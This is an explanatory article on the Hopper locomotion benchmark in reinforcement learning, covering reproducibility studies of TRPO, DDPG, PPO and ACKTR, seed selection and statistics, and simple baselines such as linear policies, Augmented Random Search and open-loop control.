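Moderate difficulty is also documented. The 2020 paper mentions it, and Dorner chose these tasks partly because they allow many partial solutions between failure and success. Gymnasium's documentation lists its MuJoCo tasks in roughly increasing order of complexity, with Hopper between the cart-pole and humanoid tasks. Tasks that are too easy or too hard are of little use for comparing algorithms. In the TD3 comparison, six of seven algorithms got the same top score of 1,000 on InvertedPendulum, and none of rllab's algorithms scored any points in the mazes. On Hopper, the seven algorithms' scores in the TD3 comparison ranged from 1,860 to 3,564.

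Researchers checking published results in 2017 also chose Hopper for its contrast with HalfCheetah, because Hopper is less stable. An experiment in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* shows how testing on HalfCheetah alone can mislead. With a new network design, new hyperparameters and a new exploration method, but without TD3's main ideas, DDPG's final score rose from 3,163 to 8,401 on HalfCheetah but fell from 1,732 to 1,062 on Hopper.

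Researchers also used Hopper because they could compare their results with those already published. The TD3 researchers left the Gym tasks unmodified "to allow for reproducible comparison". Shared tasks also made it possible for Dorner to measure several years of progress from published learning curves. Dorner chose the tasks partly because they were popular and papers reported results on them in similar ways, then recorded how many steps each new algorithm needed to reach a fixed score. An algorithm that needed half as many steps counted as twice as efficient. On Hopper and four other Gym and rllab tasks, the best efficiency doubled about every 11 months on average, though the figure varied widely with the task and the chosen score.

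Two further reasons are inferences. The first is that Hopper is scored automatically, so nobody has to judge the robot's gait by eye, as viewers of the 2011 and 2012 videos had to. The second is pressure from reviewers, because once most papers include Hopper, leaving it out may look like an attempt to hide a bad result. Such pressure is plausible and would help explain why the task has lasted so long, but it is hard to separate from researchers' own wish for comparable numbers.

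### The cost of MuJoCo

The tasks in Gym were free, but Hopper ran on MuJoCo, a proprietary physics engine that required a paid licence after a free trial. The trial lasted 30 days, according to the installation instructions in *OpenAI Baselines* (Dhariwal, Hesse and colleagues, 2017). The licence fee made it harder for people without funding to check published results, even when the researchers had shared all their code.

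Free versions of the MuJoCo tasks soon appeared in OpenAI's Roboschool and in the PyBullet simulator. *Decaying Clipping Range in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021), for example, used PyBullet's Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah. But changing the physics engine changes the task, so these scores could not be compared with scores from MuJoCo. In the PPO paper, OpenAI's researchers demonstrated a running humanoid in Roboschool but compared algorithms on the MuJoCo tasks. Many researchers apparently cared more about comparing their work with existing results than about using a free simulator.

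DeepMind acquired MuJoCo in October 2021 and open-sourced it in 2022, which made the engine free for everyone. The Gym tasks then switched to DeepMind's new software for controlling MuJoCo from Python.

### Where the task stands now

The best available figure for how widely researchers use these tasks is the Farama Foundation's rough estimate of hundreds or thousands of papers, which covers all the MuJoCo tasks together. By comparison, Dorner looked at three benchmarks that use physical robots and found that the most cited had 31 citations, with only one of the citing papers reporting a result on it.

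The Farama Foundation, which maintains the tasks, writes that the robot models date from around 2012 and are unrealistic compared with actual robots. Every release since version 1 has kept these models while fixing bugs and adding options. The foundation also says that algorithms such as TD3 and SAC can solve even the most complex of the tasks, and that the field needs harder ones. Version 5 therefore lets users load models of real machines, such as the four-legged Unitree Go1. The foundation recommends starting from Ant for four-legged robots, Humanoid for two-legged ones and Swimmer for those that swim or crawl, but it does not suggest Hopper as a starting point.

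"Solved" here means an algorithm can learn the task, but not necessarily that it will learn it in every run. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, trained two implementations of SAC on Hopper-v5 for a million steps. Over three runs each, the implementations scored 2,475 ± 614 and 2,361 ± 625, far below the task's reward threshold of 3,800.

Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite parts of reinforcement learning algorithms and kept the versions that trained best. The search raised PPO's score on Hopper from 1,920 to 3,526, but the higher score is probably somewhat inflated because the search picked the winning program by its score on the same task. Quick tasks remain useful for such searches because fully evaluating one candidate took between 4 and 10 hours on a graphics processor, and a search could involve 230 candidates. To save time, Li and colleagues gave most candidates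 only a short trial of 50,000 steps. Hopper was one of five Gymnasium locomotion tasks they used, alongside others in robot manipulation and driving.

Brax, a simulator that Google researchers released in 2021, runs thousands of copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor or similar chip, which can cut training from hours to minutes. MuJoCo Playground, released in 2025, also trains policies in parallel, using models of real four-legged robots, humanoids, arms and hands. Its developers have run the resulting policies on physical robots. Hopper policies can't be tested this way because Hopper has no physical counterpart.

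## The 2017 replication studies of TRPO and DDPG

In 2017, a researcher comparing a new algorithm with TRPO could find very different scores for TRPO on Hopper. Duan and colleagues had reported an average of 1,183 in rllab. *Q-Prop* (2016), which introduced an algorithm that combines on-policy and off-policy learning, reported a maximum of 2,486 for TRPO. A result on the OpenAI Gym website, produced with the original TRPO code, had a maximum of 3,669.

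Two papers from McGill University, which share several authors, collected these scores and added their own. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) reported an average of 2,021 for TRPO with rllab's code. About six weeks later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reported 2,965 with the OpenAI Baselines code.

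### Averages and maxima

| Source of the TRPO score | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, rllab | 1,183 | not given |
| *Q-Prop* | not given | 2,486 |
| Gym website, original TRPO code | not given | 3,669 |
| Islam and colleagues, rllab code | 2,021 | 3,229 |
| Henderson and colleagues, Baselines code | 2,965 | 3,034 |

The scores span almost 2,500 points, from the lowest average to the highest maximum. Islam and colleagues reported both an average and a maximum for the same runs, and the two differ by 1,208 points, so mixing averages with maxima could account for about half of the span. It cannot explain all of it, because the maxima alone range from 2,486 to 3,669.

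The lowest score, 1,183, is also an average over the whole of training, and it comes from rllab's shorter version of the task, where a robot that hops at 2.8 m/s throughout earns about 1,900 points instead of 3,800. It may therefore represent quite good hopping.

Even the two McGill averages measure different things. The 2,965 matches the mean score at the end of training in another table by Henderson and colleagues. The 2,021 appears to be an average over the whole of training, which would explain why it is so far below the maximum. The reported number of episodes also implies that the 2,021 came from about 12.5 million steps, while Henderson and colleagues trained for 2 million.

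When Islam and colleagues extended training from 2,500 to 5,000 rounds, the average fell from 2,526 to 2,421 while the maximum rose from 3,456 to 3,476. The maximum cannot fall as training continues, so a paper that reports only the maximum hides any decline caused by longer training.

DDPG's scores varied even more, from an average of 267 in rllab to maxima of 2,604 in *Q-Prop* and 3,296 in a third paper.

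### The design of the two studies

Islam and colleagues tested TRPO and DDPG on Hopper and HalfCheetah. They used rllab's code for TRPO and the *Q-Prop* code for DDPG because other papers had used this code for comparisons. They changed one hyperparameter at a time and averaged five runs for each setting. They then trained each algorithm ten more times with the best settings, changing only the random seed.

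They name the task as Gym's Hopper-v1 but say that the policy receives 20 numbers, which is true of rllab's Hopper, while Gym's provides 11. The scores suggest that they used Gym's version, because a robot would have to average about 6 m/s to earn 3,476 points in rllab's 500 steps.

Henderson and colleagues added two algorithms, PPO and ACKTR. Wu, Mansimov and colleagues (2017) had just introduced ACKTR in *Scalable trust-region method for deep reinforcement learning using Kronecker-factored approximation*. ACKTR limits policy changes as TRPO does, but it calculates each update with an approximation that takes less computation. Henderson and colleagues ran every configuration five times, using the same five seeds, and averaged the returns of the last 100 episodes. Their ± is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With five runs,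 the standard deviation is about 2.2 times the number after the ±.

### One algorithm in three codebases

Researchers often write their own version of an existing algorithm or take one from a shared library. To see whether this choice matters, Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO with three codebases, using a policy network with two layers of 64 units in each:

| TRPO codebase | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
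|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

On Hopper, the Baselines code scored more than twice as much as rllab's. On HalfCheetah, the Baselines code scored lowest, with about a tenth of the original code's score. A researcher could make TRPO a strong or a weak competitor by choosing a codebase, and the choice that favours TRPO on one task can greatly lower its score on the other.

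The codebases differed in at least two ways. TRPO uses a value function to predict future rewards, and rllab's TensorFlow code offered only a linear one, while the others used a neural network. According to the paper's supplement, the rllab and original versions also collected 20,000 steps of data before each update, compared with 5,000 for Baselines, which allows 100 updates in 2 million steps instead of 400. The amount of data per update cannot fully explain the difference in scores, because the original code used the same amount as rllab and scored twice as high on Hopper. Later studies traced similar gaps to particular details of the code.

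Islam and colleagues used rllab's code for their own TRPO runs, which reached a maximum of 3,229 with more data and different settings. The code could therefore learn to hop despite the low score, and at least part of the gap seems to be a difference in learning speed.

Wu and colleagues had come across the same problem. In an appendix, they compared their TRPO results with results that OpenAI had sent them. The two versions used the same network sizes and the same amount of data per update, and Wu and colleagues followed OpenAI's procedure as closely as they could. The two performed equally well on six of seven tasks, but OpenAI's version did worse on Hopper. The only known differences between them were small ones in the value function.

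For DDPG on Hopper, Henderson and colleagues reported 1,632 with Baselines, 593 with the *Q-Prop* code and 749 with rllab. A second table in the same paper lists 343 for the *Q-Prop* code and 394 for rllab, for what appears to be the same configuration.

### Hyperparameters

Islam and colleagues found that Hopper was less sensitive to hyperparameters than HalfCheetah. They trained TRPO with three policy networks, and the largest, with layers of 400 and 300 units, did best. Its advantage over the two smaller networks was large on HalfCheetah (t = −13.4 and −11.3) but not significant on Hopper (t = −1.9 and −0.6). The t-statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its estimated standard error, so values near zero are consistent with chance. The number of stored experiences DDPG used in each update also made little difference on Hopper, but the largest number tested clearly helped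 on HalfCheetah.

These results do not show that hyperparameters matter less on Hopper. Islam and colleagues suggested that Hopper's sudden falls add variance, and more variance makes a real effect harder to detect. With five runs per setting, an improvement of several hundred points could easily go unnoticed.

Henderson and colleagues then found settings that mattered enormously. The table shows the Hopper scores for policy networks of different sizes, with each algorithm's other hyperparameters left at their defaults:

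| Units per layer | TRPO (Baselines) | PPO | ACKTR | DDPG (Baselines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 2,828 ± 70 | 2,790 ± 62 | 1,608 ± 66 | 1,632 ± 459 |
| 100, 50, 25 | 2,812 ± 88 | 2,592 ± 196 | 2,287 ± 946 | 2,142 ± 436 |
| 400, 300 | 2,909 ± 87 | 61 ± 33 | 2,577 ± 529 | 1,419 ± 313 |

With the largest network, PPO's score dropped from 2,790 to 61. A robot that earns 61 points has probably fallen within about half a second. On HalfCheetah, where PPO also collapsed, Henderson and colleagues found that the average KL divergence, a measure of how far each update changed the policy, was 33.5 times as high with the large network as with the small one. They suggested that a larger network might need a different learning rate or clipping range.

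TRPO's score hardly changed, probably because TRPO checks the KL divergence of each update and shrinks any that exceeds the limit. PPO's clipping removes the incentive for large changes but does not prevent them, so a learning rate that suits a small network can change a large network's policy far too much.

This makes it hard to say what a fair comparison would be. Giving PPO and DDPG the same network does not settle the question, because the winner depends on which network they share. PPO beats DDPG by 2,790 to 1,632 with the small network but loses by 61 to 1,419 with the 400-by-300 network, which Duan and colleagues had already used for DDPG. Tuning each algorithm separately avoids this problem, but it takes many more runs, and researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's algorithm than their own. Islam and colleagues noted that *Q-Prop* had not used the network they found best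 for its TRPO and DDPG baselines.

The effect of network size also depends on whether the network represents the policy or the value function. A 400-by-300 value network barely affected PPO, which scored 2,704, but cut ACKTR's score from 1,930 to 152. ACKTR had done better with a large policy network.

The two studies reached different conclusions about TRPO's batch size, the number of steps it collects before each update. Islam and colleagues tried 1,000, 5,000 and 25,000 steps and found 25,000 best. Henderson and colleagues found 1,024 best, and performance declined as the number rose. This is probably because Islam and colleagues fixed the number of updates, so larger batches meant more data in total, while Henderson and colleagues' standard procedure fixed the total number of steps, so larger batches meant fewer updates.

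### DDPG and the temptation to stand still

Henderson and colleagues also compared the four algorithms at their default settings. They estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping: they drew five scores at random from the five they had, with repeats allowed, recalculated the mean, and did this 10,000 times. These are the means, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets:

| Algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
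|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) | 1,254 (999 to 1,464) |
| PPO | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) |
| ACKTR | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) |
| DDPG | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) |

The four algorithms' ranking on HalfCheetah is exactly the reverse of their ranking on Hopper. A paper that showed only HalfCheetah results would present DDPG as the best of the four, and Henderson and colleagues called such a choice unfair.

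Henderson and colleagues attributed DDPG's weakness on Hopper to the robot's instability. DDPG explores by adding noise to its actions, and on Hopper a little noise can cause a fall. The stored experience then contains many attempts that ended early, which makes it difficult to estimate how much an action is worth. A safer strategy is to survive for the full 1,000 steps without travelling far, and they thought DDPG's learning curve showed that it had learned to do this.

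The scores suggest that this happened in some runs and not others. If all five robots had only stood, the mean would have been about 1,000 with almost no spread. Three standing robots and two that scored 2,600 would give a mean of 1,640 with a standard error of about 390, which is close to the reported 1,632 ± 459. Islam and colleagues' DDPG runs fit the explanation better. Their average was 858 after 5,000 rounds, and they reached their maximum of 1,642 within the first 500.

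Several of the differences on Hopper could be due to chance. DDPG scored 914 points lower than ACKTR, but a t-test gave p = 0.196, so a gap at least this large would arise about one time in five if the two algorithms were equally good. The 250-point gap between TRPO and PPO was significant by the t-test (p = 0.033) because those runs varied little. It was not significant by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test (p = 0.209), which compares whole distributions instead of means.

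To judge whether five runs were enough, Henderson and colleagues raised each algorithm's scores by 25 per cent and simulated how often a test would detect the improvement. On Hopper, the test always detected it for TRPO and PPO, but only 11 per cent of the time for ACKTR and 10 per cent for DDPG. For DDPG, 29 per cent of the simulations found a significant deterioration. This is strange, because every score had been raised, and it suggests that such a simulation is itself unreliable with only five scores.

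ACKTR's Hopper score with the default networks is also unstable. The paper reports it in three tables as 1,608, 1,930 and 2,546, although the configurations appear to be identical. This range of 938 points is wider than the gap between TRPO and ACKTR in the comparison above.

### How many runs earlier papers averaged

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs behind the results in seven earlier papers, including two not yet mentioned here. Mnih, Badia and colleagues trained policies with many copies of a task running in parallel in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The other paper, from 2017, introduced interpolated policy gradient, a successor to Q-Prop.

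| Paper | Runs, as listed by Henderson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| TRPO (2015) | 5 |
| DDPG (2015) | 5 |
| Duan and colleagues (2016) | 5 |
| Mnih and colleagues (2016) | top 5 |
| PPO (2017) | 3 to 9 |
| Interpolated policy gradient (2017) | 3 |
| Wu and colleagues (2017) | top 2, top 3 |

"Top 5" means that the researchers did more than five runs and averaged the best five. In a comparison on Atari games, Mnih and colleagues trained each new method 50 times with randomly chosen learning rates and kept the five best results. DQN, the older algorithm in the comparison, had five runs with fixed hyperparameters and no selection. Selecting the best runs was partly ordinary tuning, since the 50 runs had different learning rates, but it also favored runs with lucky seeds, which gave the new methods an advantage over DQN.

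Wu and colleagues treated their algorithms more evenly. For each one, they trained with eight seeds for up to 30 million steps and averaged the three best. The score for each run was the highest average over any ten consecutive episodes. Ten full episodes of Hopper take 10,000 steps, a three-thousandth of the training. By this measure ACKTR scored 3,916 on Hopper, TRPO scored 3,755, and A2C, a simpler relative of ACKTR, scored 3,915. (The "top 2" in the list presumably refers to their Atari results. The captions there mention two seeds but no selection, so that entry may be a mistake.)

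Selecting the best runs can distort a comparison even when the same selection is applied to every algorithm. Suppose that one algorithm's robot scores 3,800 in all eight runs, while another's scores 3,800 in three runs and falls at step 300 in the other five, scoring 1,140. The full averages are 3,800 and about 2,140, but the averages of the best three runs are both 3,800. The main difference between algorithms on Hopper may be how often they fail, and selecting the best runs can hide that difference. ACKTR and A2C may be equally good at Hopper, but their near-identical scores are not enough to establish this.

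Someone who needs only one good robot can legitimately train eight and keep the best. But this takes eight times as much data, and researchers who claim that their method learns from little data should count all of it. Henderson and colleagues made a similar exception for algorithms that explicitly include seed selection.

Some software made selection easy. Islam and colleagues pointed out that several well-known codebases, including rllab, contained code for finding the best random seed.

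### Ten identical runs in two groups

The best-known experiment in the two studies tested whether random seeds alone could produce an apparent difference between algorithms. Islam and colleagues took their ten TRPO runs with the best settings, divided them at random into two groups of five, and plotted each group's average learning curve. Both groups used the same algorithm, code and hyperparameters, but a reader who saw the curves labelled as different algorithms would conclude that one was better.

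The curves differed significantly on HalfCheetah (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016) but not on Hopper (t = 2.22, p = 0.18).

Henderson and colleagues reported the HalfCheetah result again with the same t and p values, so they evidently used the same runs. Their main text plots only HalfCheetah, as does the version they published at the AAAI conference. The Hopper curves are in a supplement, and the Hopper test is in a footnote of the earlier paper. This may be why retellings often present the experiment as a finding about these tasks in general.

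Comparisons on Hopper can still mislead, despite the lack of a significant difference there. A t-statistic shrinks when the runs within each group vary a lot, as they tend to on Hopper. Islam and colleagues reported a standard deviation of between 650 and 800 points for TRPO on this task. If that is the spread between runs, two five-run averages of the same algorithm would typically differ by 400 to 500 points. Such a difference would correctly be found insignificant in a statistical test, but most papers at the time did not include one, and a reader comparing two curves by eye would still see a gap.

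Henderson and colleagues concluded that the variation between runs was enough to create "statistically different distributions". This cannot be literally true, because all ten runs came from the same distribution. Any significant difference between the two groups is therefore a false positive, which a test at the usual 5 per cent level is expected to produce in one out of 20 such comparisons. The experiment shows that false differences can occur, but a single split cannot show how often. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, and testing all of them would at least have shown whether this split was typical. Later studies used many more runs to examine how often false differences occur.

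The statistical method raises a further doubt. Islam and colleagues describe the test as an average of two-sample t-tests "across entire training distributions", which seems to mean that they compared the groups at many points along the learning curve and averaged the results. The reported t and p values support that reading, because they do not match those of a single test. In a single test of five runs against five, t = 2.22 would give p = 0.057 instead of the reported 0.18, and t = −9.09 would give about 0.00002 instead of 0.0016.

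Averaging over a thousand points on the curve adds much less evidence than a thousand independent comparisons would, because a run that is ahead after a million steps will usually still be ahead a few thousand steps later. An average of p-values is also not itself a p-value, but doubling it gives a safe upper limit, however closely the tests are related. For HalfCheetah that limit is 0.0032, so if each test was valid, a random split should produce a result this extreme at most about once in 300 attempts.

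Islam and colleagues may have hit on a very unusual split. The tests may also have treated many episodes from the same run as independent observations, which would make small differences look highly significant. In another footnote, they say that they ran t-tests on "the sample rollouts", meaning individual episodes, but the published description does not settle the matter. A safer method is to reduce each run to one number, such as its final return, and run one test on the ten numbers. Henderson and colleagues did this when they compared algorithms, but not for the split.

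Neither paper established how many runs would be enough. Islam and colleagues recommended more than five, and Henderson and colleagues declined to name a number. Both asked researchers to publish all their hyperparameters. Henderson and colleagues added that a reimplemented baseline should match the original code's scores before anyone compares a new algorithm with it.

Some later accounts misdescribe the experiments. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes that Henderson and colleagues trained PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC on six MuJoCo tasks, with all hyperparameters fixed and only the seed varying. Henderson and colleagues trained four algorithms (PPO, TRPO, DDPG and ACKTR) on at most four tasks, and much of their paper is about changing the hyperparameters. They could not have tested TD3 or SAC, because the papers introducing them came out in 2018. Rawat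 also reports that learning curves from different seeds did not overlap, but does not mention that the published example was HalfCheetah or that the same test on Hopper found no significant difference.

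## Linear policies and random search on the same tasks

The algorithms in the McGill studies trained neural networks with thousands of parameters. Earlier in 2017, in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues had looked for the simplest methods that work on the Gym tasks. They found that a policy with a few dozen parameters could make Hopper hop about as well as a neural network could.

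### Hopping without a deep network

A linear policy computes each torque as a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. Hopper has 11 observations and three torques, so a linear policy has 33 weights and three constants, compared with about 5,100 parameters for PPO's network on the same task. Rajeswaran and colleagues added random noise to the torques for exploration.

They also tested a slightly richer policy, which they called a radial basis function (RBF) policy. It first converts the observations s into features of the form

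y = sin((p₁s₁ + … + p₁₁s₁₁) / c + φ)

where c is a fixed scale and the numbers p and φ are random and never change. Training adjusts only the weights between the features and the torques, so this is a small neural network whose first layer doesn't learn.

The researchers trained both policies with a natural policy gradient, scaling each update by how much it changes the policy's behaviour. These are their Hopper results:

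| Policy | Score with noise | Score without noise | Episodes to reach 3,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3,466 | 3,651 | 13,920 |
| RBF | 3,590 | 3,810 | 8,640 |
| Neural network (TRPO) | 3,668 | not given | 10,000 |

The network's score came from the Gym website and is apparently the result that the McGill researchers listed as 3,669. The linear policy's 3,651 corresponds to hopping at about 2.65 m/s for a full episode. The linear policy needed more episodes than TRPO to reach the threshold, but each update took little computation, and Rajeswaran and colleagues reported that linear policies trained almost 20 times faster. They averaged their learning curves over only three runs, so the differences between the scores mean little, but three runs are enough to show that a good linear policy for Hopper exists.

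### Narrow starting states

Every episode of Gym Hopper starts from almost the same upright pose and ends as soon as the robot falls, so a policy only has to work in the states that one repeating gait passes through. Rajeswaran and colleagues showed that the trained policies could do little outside those states. Their two-legged walker walked very well from its usual start, but a small push could make it fall, and it could not get up.

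They then designed harder versions of the tasks. The new reward for Hopper was

r = v − 3(h − h*)² − 0.1‖a‖²

where h is the height of the torso and h* is the desired height. There was no survival bonus and no early termination. The researchers also varied the starting states much more widely (the walker sometimes started flat on the ground) and changed physical properties such as mass and motor strength. Hopper learned to get up and then hop away, as the planner-controlled hopper had done in 2011. Todorov was a co-author of both papers.

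To test robustness, they pushed Hopper and the walker for half a second and measured how far each robot travelled. They compared policies trained under the standard conditions, without early termination, and with varied starting states. The varied starting states were important for the best results, although training included no pushes.

On the harder walker task, the linear policy could get up and move forward, but an RBF policy with 500 features and a neural network both learned more efficient gaits. The linear policy therefore succeeds on the standard tasks partly because they expose a policy to few situations.

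### How Augmented Random Search works

Rajeswaran and colleagues had simplified the policy but still trained it with a policy gradient. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) also replaced the policy gradient, using Augmented Random Search (ARS). Policy gradient methods vary the robot's actions at random and make the successful ones more likely. ARS varies the policy's weights instead and learns only from the total return of each episode.

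The policy is a table of weights M, with 3 rows and 11 columns for Hopper, and all the weights start at zero. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw N random directions. Each direction δ is a table of the same size as M, filled with random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. For each direction, run one episode with the weights M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. Call the returns r₊ and r₋.
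3. Rank the directions by the better of their two returns and keep the best b.
4. Update the weights:

M_new = M + α / (b × σ_R) × sum of (r₊ − r₋)δ over the b directions

Here α is the step size and σ_R is the standard deviation of the 2b returns. Each direction's term moves the weights along that direction if r₊ is greater than r₋, and the opposite way if it is smaller.

Suppose a policy has just two weights, (0.50, −0.20), and that N = 3, b = 2 and α = 0.01.

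| Direction | r₊ | r₋ | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, −0.5) | 1,280 | 720 | yes |
| (−0.5, 1.0) | 960 | 1,040 | yes |
| (0.3, 0.8) | 300 | 250 | no |

The four remaining returns have a standard deviation of 200. The weighted sum is 560 × (1.0, −0.5) − 80 × (−0.5, 1.0) = (600, −360). Multiplying by 0.01 / (2 × 200) gives a step of (0.015, −0.009), so the new weights are (0.515, −0.209).

Without the division by σ_R, this step would be 200 times as large. The scaling matters more as training progresses, because a small change to a good policy can make the robot fall and greatly change the return. On Humanoid, Mania and colleagues found that unscaled steps would have become a thousand times larger after 300 rounds.

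In the reviews that NIPS (2018), a machine learning conference, published with a later version of the paper, one reviewer worried that the weights would jump far if all the returns were nearly equal, since σ_R would then be close to zero. But the differences shrink along with σ_R, and their average size can never exceed 2σ_R. A more realistic problem is that the algorithm still takes a step of ordinary size when the differences are only noise.

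ARS also normalises the observations. It subtracts each observation's average so far and divides by its standard deviation, so that a number which ranges from 90 to 100 does not dominate one which ranges from −1 to 1. On Hopper, this made an enormous difference:

| Version of ARS | Episodes to reach 3,120 |
|---|---|
| Raw observations, all directions | 89,493 |
| Raw observations, best directions | 51,840 |
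| Normalised observations, all directions | 3,013 |
| Normalised observations, best directions | 1,973 |

Normalising the states cut the number of episodes ARS needed by a factor of about 30 when it used all directions. Dropping the worst directions then reduced the remaining number by a third.

### Comparison with TRPO, PPO and SAC

The best version of ARS needed about a fifth as many episodes as TRPO's 10,000. To reach a score of 3,403, it took 2 million steps on average, while TRPO took 4.56 million. Mania and colleagues also compared the highest point on each algorithm's average learning curve within a fixed number of steps:

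| Steps | ARS | Other algorithms, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3,047 | PPO 2,300, TRPO 2,000, A2C 900, CEM 500 |
| 2 million | 3,306 | SAC 3,000, soft Q-learning 1,500, TRPO 1,250, DDPG 1,100 |

The ARS paper reports new runs only for ARS and takes the other scores from plots in the PPO and SAC papers. TRPO's score appears to fall when the amount of data doubles. Each score is a maximum, so it can't fall with more data, and the two papers must have used different versions of TRPO or different settings. ARS's lead over TRPO at 2 million steps therefore depends partly on which paper's TRPO result is used. ARS's lead over SAC is small, and on HalfCheetah SAC was far ahead, with about 11,500 against 5,024 after 10 million steps.

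### One hundred random seeds

ARS needs so little computation that Mania and colleagues could run an unusually large test. They had chosen its settings using three random seeds, and the results above come from the same three. They then trained again with those settings on 100 new random seeds.

About 70 per cent of the 100 Hopper runs reached a high score. Some of the failed runs would have succeeded with more training, while others had settled into a poor way of moving. On Walker2d, only 20 per cent of runs succeeded.

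Three runs can easily miss a failure rate of 30 per cent, because all three will succeed about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). Tuning makes the problem worse. The grid of settings that Mania and colleagues published for Hopper allows 84 combinations. If each had the same 70 per cent chance of success, we would expect about 29 to succeed on all three seeds by luck, and a researcher who picked the best of these would see no failures.

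Tuning also uses data that papers rarely count. Testing 84 combinations of settings with three seeds each takes 252 runs. If each run had lasted only 1,973 episodes, the search would have used about 500,000 episodes to find the settings with which training takes 1,973. Mania and colleagues themselves asked whether a fair measure of sample use should include the data used to test every setting that researchers tried.

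In March 2018, Mania, Guy and Recht presented ARS mainly as a method that matched the best existing ones. In the December version, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, they instead stressed that a more thorough evaluation "reveals worse performance" and that the field's usual tests were too optimistic. The 100 runs support this for ARS, but they cannot show how often TRPO or SAC would fail, because nobody ran those algorithms 100 times for the comparison.

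### Why searching over weights can work

*Exploration in Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2018) explains why it may not matter on the Gym tasks that random search ignores which actions in an episode earned the reward. On Hopper, a method that varies a linear policy's weights searches over 33 numbers, while one that varies the actions searches over 3,000 in a full episode (3 torques at each of 1,000 steps).

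Their rule is to vary the policy's weights if there are far fewer weights than the number of torques multiplied by the number of steps, and to vary the actions otherwise. By this rule, random search would lose its advantage with PPO's network, which has 5,100 parameters, because that product is only 3,000 for Hopper. Evolution Strategies, an earlier form of random search that trained neural networks, needed 31.6 million steps to reach a score of 3,403 on Hopper, about 16 times as many as ARS. This fits the rule, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

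A few months later, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, derived limits on how many samples each approach needs to get close to a point where small changes no longer help:

- varying the weights: proportional to d² / ε³
- varying the actions: proportional to p²H⁴ / ε⁴

Here d is the number of weights, p is the number of torques, H is the length of an episode, and ε is the required accuracy. Only the second limit grows with H. These are upper limits under simplifying assumptions, so they do not prove that either approach is always better.

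Vemula and colleagues tested the prediction on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early and they could choose any length. Varying the actions worked better in short episodes and varying the weights in longer ones, up to the 200 steps they tested. But their action-based method was very basic, with no learned value function or stored experience, so the experiment does not explain why ARS could also match SAC on Hopper.

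### Open-loop control

ARS still adjusts the torques at every step according to the robot's state. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed most of this feedback. They gave each joint a rhythm that does not depend on what happens to the robot. On Hopper, the desired angle of a joint at time t is

q(t) = a × sin(θ(t) + φ)

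where a sets how far the joint moves and φ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The angle θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so that a leg can swing forward and push off at different speeds. Three amplitudes, two relative timings and two speeds make seven numbers in total.

A simple controller turns the desired angles into torques, using the joints' actual angles and speeds. This provides some feedback, but the policy has no information about whether the torso is tilting or falling. The researchers found the seven numbers with CMA-ES, which came last on Hopper in the rllab comparison with a score of 20.

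They trained every method ten times. The table shows the mean and standard error on Hopper-v4:

| Method | Steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1 million | 4,039 ± 118 |
| ARS | 1 million | 2,538 ± 253 |
| Open-loop | 3 million | 2,056 ± 121 |
| PPO | 1 million | 1,817 ± 312 |
| Open-loop | 1 million | 1,241 ± 30 |
| DDPG | 1 million | 1,240 ± 124 |

PPO has exactly the same score and standard error on Walker2d, so one of the two entries is probably a copying mistake.

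The seven-parameter policy matched DDPG, but its score of 1,241 is only 241 points more than standing still would earn, or less than two metres of travel if the robot stays up for the full episode. Its score of 2,056 after 3 million steps is more convincing. The policy needed both speeds, because with only one it scored 986, slightly less than standing still.

An open-loop policy probably works on a one-legged robot only because every episode starts in almost the same state, so a fixed rhythm can produce almost the same successful movement each time. Raffin and colleagues acknowledged that their method cannot recover from a fall and performs worse when something pushes the robot. On a real four-legged robot with springy joints, however, their open-loop policy walked at 0.36 m/s, while a policy trained with SAC walked at 0.04 m/s, although SAC had been faster in simulation.

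### Objections to the comparisons

Mania and colleagues removed the survival bonus when training ARS because, with it, ARS tended to learn to stand still. They restored the bonus only to compute the final scores. Without the bonus, standing still earns nothing and a short forward lunge earns about 150 points, so even a clumsy attempt to move increases the reward. The published scores for TRPO, PPO and SAC come from training with the bonus. Some of those algorithms might also have learned faster without it, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of random search from that of an easier reward.

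One of the NIPS reviewers also objected to the tuning, arguing that the tasks could be called too easy if plain random search solved them, but that Mania and colleagues had customised their algorithm for each task. On Hopper, however, the version of ARS with raw observations and all directions reached 3,120, so the task does not require the extra features. But it took 89,493 episodes, about nine times as many as TRPO, so the claim that random search learns from less data does depend on those features.

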